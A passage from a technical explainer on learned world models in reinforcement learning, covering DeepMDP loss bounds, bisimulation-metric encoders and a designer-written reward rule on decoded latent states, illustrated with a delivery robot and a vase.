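With $L_R = 0.01$, $L_P = 0.02$, $K_R = 5$ and $K_P = 1$, this limit is 0.01 at the first step, where only $L_R$ remains, and 0.41 at the fifth. Someone reading the reward head would at least know how much to trust each number without interpreting the latent state. The smoothness constant $K_V$ also helps with uncertainty, because it converts the distance between two latent states into a limit on how many points their values can differ by. If two predictors disagree by 0.1 and $K_V$ is 10, the values of their predicted states differ by at most 1 point.

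All this requires small losses everywhere, including on ice the robot has never crossed. Gelada and colleagues prove a similar bound using average losses over the states and actions that a policy visits, which an agent can estimate from data. This second bound limits only the average value error under that policy, and they warn that values may be inaccurate in states the policy rarely visits.

DeepMDP training also tends to get stuck early on near a solution where the encoder maps every observation to a latent state of zero, which makes the transition loss zero. In simple environments, the reward loss eventually moves the model away from this solution, but escaping it is often much harder in Atari.

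Gelada and colleagues added the two losses to an agent that doesn't plan, and its scores improved on nearly all of the 60 Atari games tested. Predicting the next latent state worked better than reconstructing the current frame or predicting the next one. They attribute this to the irrelevant detail in frames. Predicting the next latent state also worked better than using a loss similar to value equivalence, which trains the predicted state only to give the right values and tended to hurt performance. Because the agent didn't plan, these results don't show which loss makes the best model for search.

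### Making latent distance track reward

Two states are *bisimilar* if they give the same reward for every action and lead with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. A *bisimulation metric* turns this yes-or-no relation into a distance. Zhang and colleagues train an encoder so that the distance between two latent states approximates such a metric:

$$\Big( \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\tilde p(z_i,a_i),\, \tilde p(z_j,a_j)\big) \Big)^2$$

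$W_2$ is a Wasserstein distance between the predicted next states. If two situations give rewards of 1 and 0 and then lead to the same state, their latent states should be 1 apart. If the rewards instead differ by 1 only at the next step, the latent states should be 0.9 apart when $\gamma = 0.9$.

Latent distance then has a unit, which the other losses don't provide. Under the exact metric, states that are close together must have similar optimal values, so disagreement between latent predictors would show roughly how much reward is at stake. The reward head should also be less sensitive to irrelevant parts of the image.

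However, this loss requires merging that value equivalence merely allows. An intact vase and a broken one that never affect the reward should be at a distance of zero, so training removes the difference between them. It would also train the delivery robot's encoder to ignore gloss, which would keep the uncertainty estimate for ice low. DeepMDP is less strict. It prevents the encoder from merging states with different future rewards, but doesn't require it to merge the rest. (In one small test it did so anyway, giving almost the same latent states to four identical race tracks.)

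The exact metric compares two states under every action. Zhang and colleagues' loss uses only the actions in the data, so an encoder trained with it could merge a room that has a valuable lever with one that doesn't if the agent never pulls levers. Rare rewards are also a problem, because an encoder that merges all states has a loss of zero when every recorded reward is the same. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) notes that many real tasks give mostly zero or constant rewards.

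Zhang and colleagues tested robustness to distraction by placing natural videos behind simulated robots and by using a simulated highway with changing weather and light. Their agent did substantially better than agents trained with reconstruction or contrastive losses. The method doesn't use capacity to represent clouds, as a decoder would, but it also loses any detail that might matter for a later reward. Their agent doesn't plan with its model, so its success isn't evidence about search or uncertainty.

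### A written reward rule on decoded states

None of these losses gives the reward head an output that a person can understand without knowing what the latent state represents. A more direct approach is to replace the head with a rule written by the designers. A decoder $D$ turns each latent state into named facts, such as the robot's position and whether the vase is intact, and the rule computes the reward from them:

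$$r = f\big(D(z),\, a,\, D(z')\big)$$

The robot's rule could be "1 on arrival, minus 0.4 if the vase was intact before this step and is broken after it". Anyone can read it, and it means the same thing in a new house. If the owner changes her mind, she can edit the rule, recompute the stored rewards and retrain the value head without collecting new experience.

The remaining risk is that the decoder makes errors. If it gives a probability $p$ that the short route breaks the vase, that route scores $1 - 0.4p$, so the robot takes the detour, worth 0.9, only if $p$ is above 0.25. A search also tends to select paths that the decoder gets wrong. If 50 different paths would break the vase, and the decoder has an independent 2% chance of wrongly reporting the vase intact for each one, there is a 64% chance that it reports at least one of them as safe. The search would then rank that path above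 the detour.

The decoder has to work on predicted states, and the evidence from MuZero is discouraging. Ye and colleagues couldn't decode these states without a consistency loss, and Guei and colleagues' decoders lost small moving objects even after training with the agent. A decoder that outputs a few named facts might do better than one that draws whole images, because it doesn't have to use capacity on irrelevant background detail. But it needs labelled examples, and the encoder has to retain every fact the rule uses.

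The decoder can also reintroduce ambiguity about the goal. In CoinRun, a designer could define the reward as "10 points for touching the coin". If the decoder learns what "touching the coin" looks like only from levels where the coin is next to the end wall, it may report a coin whenever the character reaches the wall. This is easier to fix than the same problem in a reward head, because people can label images of coins in other places without waiting for the agent to earn rewards there.

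Uncertainty also becomes easier to check. A person can compare "the vase is broken, 90% likely" with labelled images, including deliberately unusual ones, but can't do the same with disagreement between unnamed numbers. However, several decoders that use the same latent state will still agree if the encoder has merged the two situations. The value head is also still a learned function of the latent state, even if the designers have written the rule clearly.
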